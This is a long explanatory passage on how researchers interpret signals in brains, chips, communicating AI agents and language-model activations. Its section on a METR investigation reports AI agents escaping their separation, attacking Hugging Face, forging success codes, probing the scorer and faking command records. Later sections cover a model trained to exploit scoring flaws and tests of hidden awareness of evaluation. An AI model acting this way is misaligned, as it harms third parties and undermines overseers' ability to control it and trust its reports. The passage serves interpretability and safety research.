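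In hearing research, for example, neuroscientists thought for decades that cells in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, encoded the difference in loudness between the two ears, which helps us locate high-pitched sounds. As Brette recounts, a 2018 study found that experimenters had been recording from interneurons, which act locally, and had missed the principal cells, which send signals to other areas. The principal cells fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side. The interneurons may still do something useful, but the pattern experimenters had measured wasn't the one sent to other areas.

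Lee de-Wit and colleagues made a related argument about brain scans in *Is Neuroimaging Measuring Information in the Brain?* (2016). In Claude Shannon's theory, a message has a sender and a receiver. When a program works out from a scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house, the experimenter is the receiver. De-Wit and colleagues wanted researchers to treat the brain as the receiver instead, and ask what other parts of the brain could do with the activity.

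One way to start is to compare what can be read from the scan with the person's answers. Suppose a program identifies the picture from the scan 80% of the time, while the person names it correctly 70% of the time. If the program is still right 80% of the time on the trials that the person gets wrong, the person's answer may not depend on the pattern the program found. This isn't conclusive, because the mistake could have arisen between seeing the picture and naming it.

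### The replies to Brette

Many commentators on Brette's original article accepted part of his criticism. De-Wit and colleagues agreed that neuroscientists focus too much on what an experimenter can decode, and repeated that the important question is what the brain can decode. Brette wasn't satisfied, because the brain doesn't literally turn spikes back into the angle of a bar. But their proposal doesn't need the word "decode", because we can ask instead whether a difference in one group of neurons affects other neurons and what the animal does.

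Huetz and colleagues pointed to experiments that check whether the brain relies on the patterns observers find in neural activity. Electrically stimulating the auditory nerve makes people hear something, and stimulating the visual cortex biases what they see. Brette replied that he had never denied that neural activity has effects. He doubts that talk of codes correctly describes how those effects arise.

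Jones and Kording wanted neuroscientists to support correlations with interventions. Brette replied with the example of an office that has twelve employees and ten parking spaces. People who arrive early find a space, and any latecomer who starts arriving early will find one too. Both the correlation and the intervention seem to support the boss when he tells everyone to get up earlier, but two people will still have nowhere to park. The intervention correctly shows that one employee can get a space by arriving early, but it doesn't show that everyone can.

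Another commentary, by Barack and Jaegle, argued that a system full of loops can still consist of simple links between pairs of parts. Brette compares this to three gears that all touch one another. Any two would turn, but the three together lock, so someone could correctly describe how every pair behaves and still not know that the machine can't move.

The psychologist Gallistel defended the idea of neural codes with the example of animals that find their way by the sun. He argued that to hold the right course, the brain must subtract the sun's current direction from the direction of the goal, so it must encode both angles. Brette replied that the behaviour shows only that the animal acts as if it did this subtraction. The philosopher Justin Garson defended the idea by arguing that it helped the physiologist Edgar Adrian discover, in the early twentieth century, that neurons fire faster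 as a stimulus gets stronger. Brette thinks Adrian could have made the discovery without it, since people study how air pressure relates to rain without supposing that either encodes the other.

Brette is persuasive about what a correlation can show. His wider claim, that coding is a poor model of how the brain works, is harder to assess, and he makes exceptions to it. For example, he accepts that we can reasonably treat the optic nerve as a communication channel, since nearly everything we see passes through it. The wider dispute matters less for an outsider studying drums, because drummers do send messages to listeners. But the outsider could still wrongly assume that listeners use the same features of the drumming as the outsider does.

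### Testing the methods on a known machine

These methods are hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried them on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, and had it run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record all 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny switches, so they had far better data than anyone has for a brain.

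First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to different parts of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to whether the games started, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game may happen to need a job that another doesn't. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

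Next they looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. Some showed a strong relationship, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness. As with the drummer's fatigue, an observer can read a pattern that the machine doesn't use for that purpose. A further analysis did better. It looked for a few shared patterns in the activity of all the transistors, and picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

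But the analyses didn't reveal how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. The games are lists of such instructions, and they aren't stored in the chip. Brains differ from chips, so methods that fail on a chip could still work on a brain. The experiment does show that researchers can use plentiful data and standard methods and still reach confident, wrong conclusions. Interventions can mislead them too. Disabling a transistor correctly showed that a game relied on it, but gave a misleading idea of what the transistor was for.

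### Messages that nobody heeds

Researchers can build both the sender and the receiver by training artificial agents to exchange messages. This work became popular in the late 2010s, with neural networks that were tiny by today's standards. The agents begin with signals that mean nothing and learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Doing well does not by itself show that they have invented a language.

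In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) wrote that communication requires both positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening, where a message changes what another agent believes or does. Most of the measures they found in earlier work tested only positive signalling.

One such measure, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Instantaneous coordination uses the other agent's next action instead. This does measure listening, but it can fail to detect listening when the right response to a message depends on the situation.

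Suppose a drummer announces each day whether he will take the north path or the south path. A woman who owes him money takes the same path when she can pay and the other path when she can't. If she can pay on half the days, over a year she goes north after half of the "north" messages and half of the "south" ones. The mutual information between his messages and her choice of path is zero, although she listens carefully every day.

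To catch cases like this, Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. They take a single game, swap in each possible message, and calculate how the other agent's choice of action changes. They average over games only after doing this for each one. On any given day, changing the drummer's message would change the woman's path, so the measured influence would be one bit. The researcher has to control the message to use this measure, which the outsider can't do.

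They then trained pairs of agents on simple games. Each agent could see a table of the rewards that every combination of actions would bring both players. The agents exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The rewards changed randomly each round, so knowing what the other agent was about to do should have been useful.

Speaker consistency was well above what random messages would give, and the researchers could see one agent clearly signalling its next action. But in games with two actions per player, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent in 89.3% of cases. With eight actions, the figure was 99.9%. In a further test, they replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it, throughout training. The senders' messages still matched their own actions about as well:

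| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show why. Each agent normally used one network to choose both its action and its message. As the network learned which action to take, it sorted situations into groups, and its messages reflected those groups even when nobody had trained them to. With separate networks, the relationship between messages and actions almost disappeared, although some remained in the games with four actions. The messages revealed the agent's choice much as a drummer's tempo reveals his fatigue. The other agent had little reason to listen, because it could predict the choice about as well from the table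 of rewards.

Lowe and colleagues reported this failure in one kind of game and didn't claim that it was common. The listener in *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) passed the test. Its causal influence score reached 1.0, and it gave more weight to messages as its success rate rose above the 50% that an agent could achieve without communication.

Cutting off the messages is a poor substitute for this test, because neural networks can fail when their input looks unfamiliar. An agent might do worse without messages even if they had never given it any information. Passing the test doesn't prove much about meaning either. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". An agent that reacted the same way to every message, as people might jump at any loud drum, would meet the original definition,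 which only compares receiving a message with receiving a blank.

### Agents that could discuss noise

An observer can be wrong about what a message conveys even when the listener relies on it. In a common training game, two agents see the same two photographs. One sends a symbol for one of the photographs, and the other has to guess which one is meant. If the agents usually succeed with pictures of dogs, boats and chairs, an observer might suppose that the symbols name kinds of object.

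In *How agents see things* (2018), Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni tested whether two agents trained on photographs relied on the objects in them. The agents still communicated successfully when they were given images of random noise, which contained no objects. Their internal representations of the pictures had also become very similar to each other, but didn't capture what kinds of object the pictures showed.

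The symbols must have conveyed some other difference between the images, perhaps in colour or texture. In photographs, such differences often vary with the kind of object, so a researcher who tested only photographs could compile a convincing but mistaken dictionary of object names. Karl von Frisch made the same sort of mistake when he concluded that one bee dance meant nectar and another meant pollen. Testing with noise removed the objects but kept other differences between the images. In the bee experiments, offering identical food at two distances separated the effect of distance from that of food type.

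### Translating by what a listener would believe

In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They translate a message in "neuralese", their name for messages that neural networks invent, by finding the human message that would lead a listener to the most similar beliefs.

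They measure the distance between two sets of beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability a listener would give to situation x after hearing the agent's message, and q(x) is the probability after hearing the human message. The result is zero when both messages lead to the same beliefs. The full method also averages over what the listener might already know.

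Suppose the speaker is looking at a red, orange or pink patch, each equally likely. After hearing the agent's message, a listener should assign them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The English word "red" would give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and "bright" would give 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The divergence from the message's probabilities is about 0.05 bits for "red" and 0.48 bits for "bright", so "red" is the better translation.

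An alternative is to choose whatever people say most often in the situations where the agent sends its message. If people call the red patch "bright" 60% of the time and "red" 35% of the time, this method would give "bright", which gives the listener much less information than "red".

Andreas and colleagues tested their method on games about colours and pictures of birds, and on a driving game in which two players had to avoid a collision. It generally worked better than matching messages by how often they occurred in the same situations. Players who communicated through the translations lost little reward compared with players who shared a language. Andreas and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a translation that closely preserves beliefs can't reduce the players' reward by much.

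This criterion concerns the listener, but the formula uses the beliefs an ideal listener should form from how the speaker uses messages. It can therefore produce a sensible translation even if the real listener ignores the message. The test with actual players is essential because it shows whether anyone can use the translated message. An outsider would also need a record, as Andreas and colleagues had, of what people say in the same situations in a language the outsider already knows.

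### What 1,200 agents were trying to do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks found a way to write to one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports how two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research tried to work out what the agents were doing and why.

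The investigators had far more information than the outsider. The messages were mostly in a compressed form of English, and about 1,300 transcripts recorded what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. The investigators could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that sent them.

In some cases they could also see that an agent had acted on a message. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed it, and the first agent noted the veto in its reasoning and apparently didn't send the email. Other signals had no such effect. One agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it to everyone, but nobody used it.

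The agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face was harder to establish, because they would have searched private data whether they wanted to steal answers to their tasks or to learn about the scorer, the program that would mark their work. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn about the scorer. Many agents were already confident that their own task was impossible, and they had found a way to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, so they would have had little reason to go on if they had wanted only the answers.

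According to METR, the agents went on because they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI ran no such check, and an investigator who assumed the agents knew this would have found their behaviour baffling. Their mistake was reasonable, though, because they had based their expectation on a paper about the test.

METR also counted the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Most agents had several reasons. An AI system judged the main reason to be understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%, but METR says these two motives were often hard to separate.

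We should treat these numbers cautiously, because the AI system also assigned the original labels and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail. Suppose it recognised every agent that was interested in the scorer, but also labelled half of the others as interested. Then 94 of the 97 labels would be correct. If it mislabelled nine out of ten of the others, only 70 would be correct. METR doesn't know the true error rate. The labelling system was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. In at least 96 of them, an agent had faked the record of a command, though the cases METR found were small tests.

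The investigators could read the words but still made basic mistakes. At first they thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of a project. On their third visit, with a fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name.

METR also couldn't repeat the events with one message changed to see whether an agent would still have joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and METR couldn't question it.

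## Interpreting the internal signals of language models

Researchers with a working copy of a language model can run the kind of test that METR couldn't, as often as they like. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations. Researchers can record all of them, run the same input again, and change any of them to see how the output changes.

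The outsider listening to drums can only record. But a drummer could settle an argument about what a phrase meant by reciting its words, and nobody can do that for an activation. Only later layers of the same network use it, and no community has agreed on what it stands for. Researchers can ask the model about its internal state, but the reply is just more output, which may be wrong or dishonest.

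### A spy in the Hurrian government

*The Hittite problem* (Arora, 2023) compares the researcher to a spy the Hittite king has sent to watch his Hurrian allies. The spy wants to know who is in charge of what in the Hurrian government. The spy can tamper with everything that reaches the government, such as weather reports and tax records, and can see what it decides. But the government's offices write to each other in a code so complex that no single official understands it.

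One approach is to collect old coded messages, along with the decisions that followed, and train a program called a probe to predict the decisions from the messages. To look for cats in a network that processes pictures, researchers train a probe to tell cat pictures from other pictures using only the network's activations. If the probe does well on new pictures, the activations contain enough information to pick out cats.

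As with the tired drummer's tempo, the network may not use that information. The probe may also supply some of the knowledge itself. Arora imagines a network whose activations record only which word it has just read, with a separate number for each word. A large enough probe could learn from examples which of those words are nouns. The network would then seem to recognise nouns, although only the probe contained a list of them.

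To find out which messages matter, the spy has to interfere with them. Researchers do this to a network by removing a signal or replacing it with something uninformative, which they call ablation. The spy could blank out a message, but a blank page might confuse the officials. Setting activations to zero carries the same risk, because zero may not mean "no information" to the network. Replacing the message with a typical one, such as "all clear", seems safer. The equivalent for a network is to use the average of many activations, but the network may never produce that value itself. The spy could also substitute old messages at random. If the government can no longer feed its people after a message is replaced, the original probably concerned agriculture.

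Copying activations from one run into another can test a more precise idea. Suppose a model completes "Ann and Tom found a mango, and Tom gave it to" with "Ann". A researcher suspects that one group of activations records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They run the model on "Sue and Bob found a coin, and Sue gave it to", then copy that group of activations from this run into the first. If the researcher is right, the model should treat the first person named as the giver and answer "Tom". If the activations instead contain the answer itself, the model should answer "Bob".

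If the model outputs "Tom", those activations affect the answer in the way the researcher predicted. They may also have other effects, and another hypothesis might predict the same answer.

### From concepts to beliefs

If these methods show that one group of activations stands for killing and another for humans, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete statement, such as "a war has started", could be either a belief or a goal of the model, and those are very different.

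In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes in AI systems, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes as they change. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

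This is a form of radical interpretation. Lewis began with the physical facts about Karl, whereas Chalmers begins with the computational facts about a system, including its structure, activations and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers come close to knowing all of this about a neural network, though nobody knows that much about a person.

Interpreting a model's internal states still requires a theory of which facts make a state a belief about one thing and not another. Chalmers finds two main principles in existing theories. According to the information principle, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present. According to the use principle, it represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the use principle often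 leaves several interpretations open. Many theories now combine the two.

Chalmers describes an experiment that met both conditions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used probes to read the colour of the tile on each square from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations for a black tile on one square into those for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a board with a white tile there.

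Another experiment relied almost entirely on use. Meng and colleagues found which activations mattered most when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then adjusted the model so that it said "Rome". The adjusted model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if it had a new belief. The researchers had probably changed something narrower than a belief, because the model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences.

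A thought log would also have to show which concepts belong together. A list of active concepts would look the same whether Greg lives in Italy and Maria in France or the other way round. With ten people who each live in a different one of ten countries, the list would fit more than 3.6 million arrangements. Feng and colleagues trained probes to find names and countries, and another probe to find which name went with which country. This let them read simple statements from the activations, but only on subjects they had chosen in advance. A useful log would also need to include beliefs that nobody had thought to look for.

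To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers counts very simple states as generalised attitudes. In this sense, a thermostat can represent a room as being at 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. This broad definition makes it easier to begin a thought log, but listing a goal in the log doesn't imply that the system wants anything the way a person does.

### Turning activations into text and back

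Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to produce descriptions without choosing the subjects in advance (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They began with two copies of the model they were studying. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation for one token at one layer and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and predicts the activation. The researchers trained both copies to make the prediction as close as possible to the original activation.

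They measured success by the share of variation that the reconstruction recovers:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score means that the description contains a lot of information about the activation, but the description could still be a wrong translation. Suppose V is the verbalizer, R is the reconstructor and s is a reversible rule for rewriting text, such as exchanging "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. A second verbalizer could apply this rule to everything it wrote, and a second reconstructor could undo it before starting work. For any activation h, the result would be

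R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Both pairs would get the same score, although one would write "mouse" wherever the other wrote "rabbit". This is the permutation argument again, and a higher score wouldn't help answer it.

To encourage descriptions in ordinary English, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and suggest what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This stage alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. In some early experiments without it, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the score rose, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a readable description.

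Starting with the summaries avoids this problem, but it means the verbalizer first learned to describe activations using another model's guesses about their contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully.

They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time. If the descriptions had relied on a code that depended on the order of the points or on particular English words, the score would probably have fallen much further. A consistent change of meaning could still survive, because the translation would use the French word for "mouse" wherever the English used "mouse".

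A better test is to edit a description and observe the model's behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of the activation between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When this change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

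This is evidence against a private code, because the edit changed the poem as the ordinary meaning of the words would suggest. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. It may also have made the model more likely to produce "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme.

A second test partly avoids this objection. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and shifted the activations to match, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit didn't specify which number to give. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

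The best evidence came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired an English translation of a prompt with an answer in the original language, and they later found such examples. Like the tablet of tripods and jars that confirmed Ventris's reading of Linear B, these examples were evidence from outside the translation.

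The verbalizer's text also contains false claims. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training while the reconstruction score improved, which is direct evidence that better reconstruction doesn't mean more accurate text.

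We can't check a claim about what a model believes just by reading a passage, as we can with a claim about the passage itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if even one description suggested that the model knew. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's written output never mentioned a test.

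This way of counting is very sensitive to errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count by chance. It is somewhat reassuring that only 2 of 50 real coding conversations counted, and both were about designing evaluations. The measure also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, and it generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. They recommend using it to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

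But the verbalizer is also a language model, so it might recognise an exam question from the activation and add that this is a test, even if the model under study had not concluded this. Making the question more realistic doesn't rule this out, because the verbalizer would also be less likely to recognise it as a test.

Even an accurate description of a model's internal signals can leave the model's attitude unclear. In one case, Opus 4.6 had correctly worked out that a sum came to 491, but the researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. This is plausible, but they had to infer it from when the words appeared, because "deception" could describe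 either noticing a discrepancy or planning to deceive.

The researchers also tested the method on a model they had trained, using documents about an invented Oxford study, to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers. AI agents with access to the verbalizer could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data. This result is useful for anyone inspecting a model, but it is weaker evidence about what the activations contain, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model and may already have contained information about the invented study.

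### Words the model is ready to say

A second Anthropic method gives much less detail but leaves less room for invention. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how small changes to an activation affect the words a model may produce later. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at that layer, and h_final is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change to h would affect each number in h_final. The researchers averaged these effects over a thousand passages. Multiplying an activation by J, then applying the model's usual output step, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say.

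Averaging over many passages removes much of the influence of any one. An activation that represents a spider may lead the model to say "eight" when the question is about legs and "web" when it is about homes. Across many passages, the activation's common effect should be to make the model more likely to say "spider".

There is no one to ask what an activation means. The method partly gets around this problem by labeling an activation with words that the activation tends to produce, since English speakers already agree on what those words mean.

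When the researchers gave a model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the list at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the part of the activation associated with "spider" for the part associated with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the unstated step produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

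The "ant" pattern might have partly represented the number 6, so the researchers also tried swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and used it to work out the number.

The researchers also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the correct one for China. This resembles the evidence Evans wanted from new combinations of words, because a pattern that meant only "Paris" wouldn't have given the right language or continent. Across a larger set of countries, months, animals and numbers, though, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

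In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the list of words during several tasks. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern an observer could read affected what the model said about the language, but something else controlled the language it wrote in.

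The readable part is also small, accounting for only 6–7% of the variation in how the model represented particular concepts. In a test where the model had to name something it had chosen, swapping this part put the new item among its five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when the researchers swapped everything else. The method therefore finds an important part of the activation, but anyone who treated the list as a complete record would miss most of what the network was processing.

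The list contains only single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two entries. It also doesn't show how concepts fit together. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a correct statement, a question or a denial, which is the problem Chalmers raised. At some points the top words make no sense to the researchers.

"Workspace" in the title refers to a neuroscientific theory of how some information in the brain becomes available for reasoning and speech. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the readable patterns have a similar function, but take no position on whether language models have experiences.

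### Many explanations for one network

Labelling individual activations doesn't explain how a network combines them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, describes how researchers try to explain behaviour by finding circuits, sets of connected parts that work together. We might expect a complete record of a very small network to reveal a single circuit with a single explanation.

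In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one network to answer 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1, and 0 otherwise. A network could do this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answer 1 if only the first is true. Or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and answer 1 if it finds either. These methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. If both inputs are 1, both checks in the first method come out true, while both checks in the second come out false.

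The network had just two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers found 85 circuits inside it that did the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1. The researchers also started with two possible methods and searched for places where the network might be carrying them out. Both methods fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, even when the researchers intervened on the intermediate steps.

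As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The task still had only four possible combinations of inputs, so the larger networks had many more parts that could explain the same small amount of behaviour. The number of interpretations fell when the researchers trained networks to do several tasks at once, though it showed no clear further fall beyond four tasks. Large language models do a huge number of tasks, which may rule out many interpretations, but nobody can search one of these models thoroughly enough to count those that remain.

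Another difficulty comes from how researchers match an explanation to a network. In the mango example, they must decide which pattern of activations corresponds to "the first person is the giver". They often allow only linear matches, which roughly means they look for the information along fixed directions in the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible match, however complicated.

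Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, any method for doing a task can be matched to any network that does it, provided the match can be complicated enough. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some setting that produces it. Under the first condition, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough match can work out what the proposed method would do next. Under the second, it can then choose activations that make the network give that answer. The match is therefore doing the computation that the researchers using it attribute to the network.

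Sutter and colleagues also tried this on language models with sentences like the one about the mango. They trained complicated matches and tested them by swapping activations between sentences. The swaps produced the predicted answers 100% of the time, even in untrained, random networks that couldn't do the task. With linear matches, the predictions were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

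The proof shows only that a suitable match exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the match it uses as an extreme case of overfitting, which might not work on new inputs. This objection is weaker against the experiments, which tested the trained matches on sentences kept out of training.

Requiring simple matches is a better reply, since the random networks then fail. But there is evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways, which researchers who allow only linear matches would miss. Researchers have to assume something about how networks store information before they can interpret them, much as Lewis assumed that some properties are more natural than others. A random network is still a useful control, like the shuffled copies of a drum sequence. If an explanation fits a random network as well as a trained one, it probably reveals little about what training produced.

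Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a single explanation of a network. If two explanations both let us predict and control it, either may be good enough for practical purposes, as long as they lead to the same predictions in the cases we care about. Someone who wants to know whether a model will behave differently outside a test needs an explanation that also holds in untested conditions, where explanations that have matched on every test so far may lead to different predictions.

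Choosing the simplest explanation is of limited help, because several can be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as explaining why the parts left out of a circuit don't matter and testing each explanation in several ways. These standards should rule out some explanations but may still leave more than one.

These results are a bigger problem for the autoencoder than for Gurnee and colleagues' method. Gurnee and colleagues calculate one linear map for each layer before they look at a particular question, so they can't adjust it to make "spider" fit. The autoencoder uses two entire language models, one to translate in each direction, which gives it far more freedom to find a match.

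Training an autoencoder on the activations of a random network would be informative. The activations would still depend on the input text, so the descriptions might contain enough information about that text to give a good reconstruction score. But the network would have no planned rhyme for the verbalizer to describe, and changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description wouldn't make the network finish a couplet.
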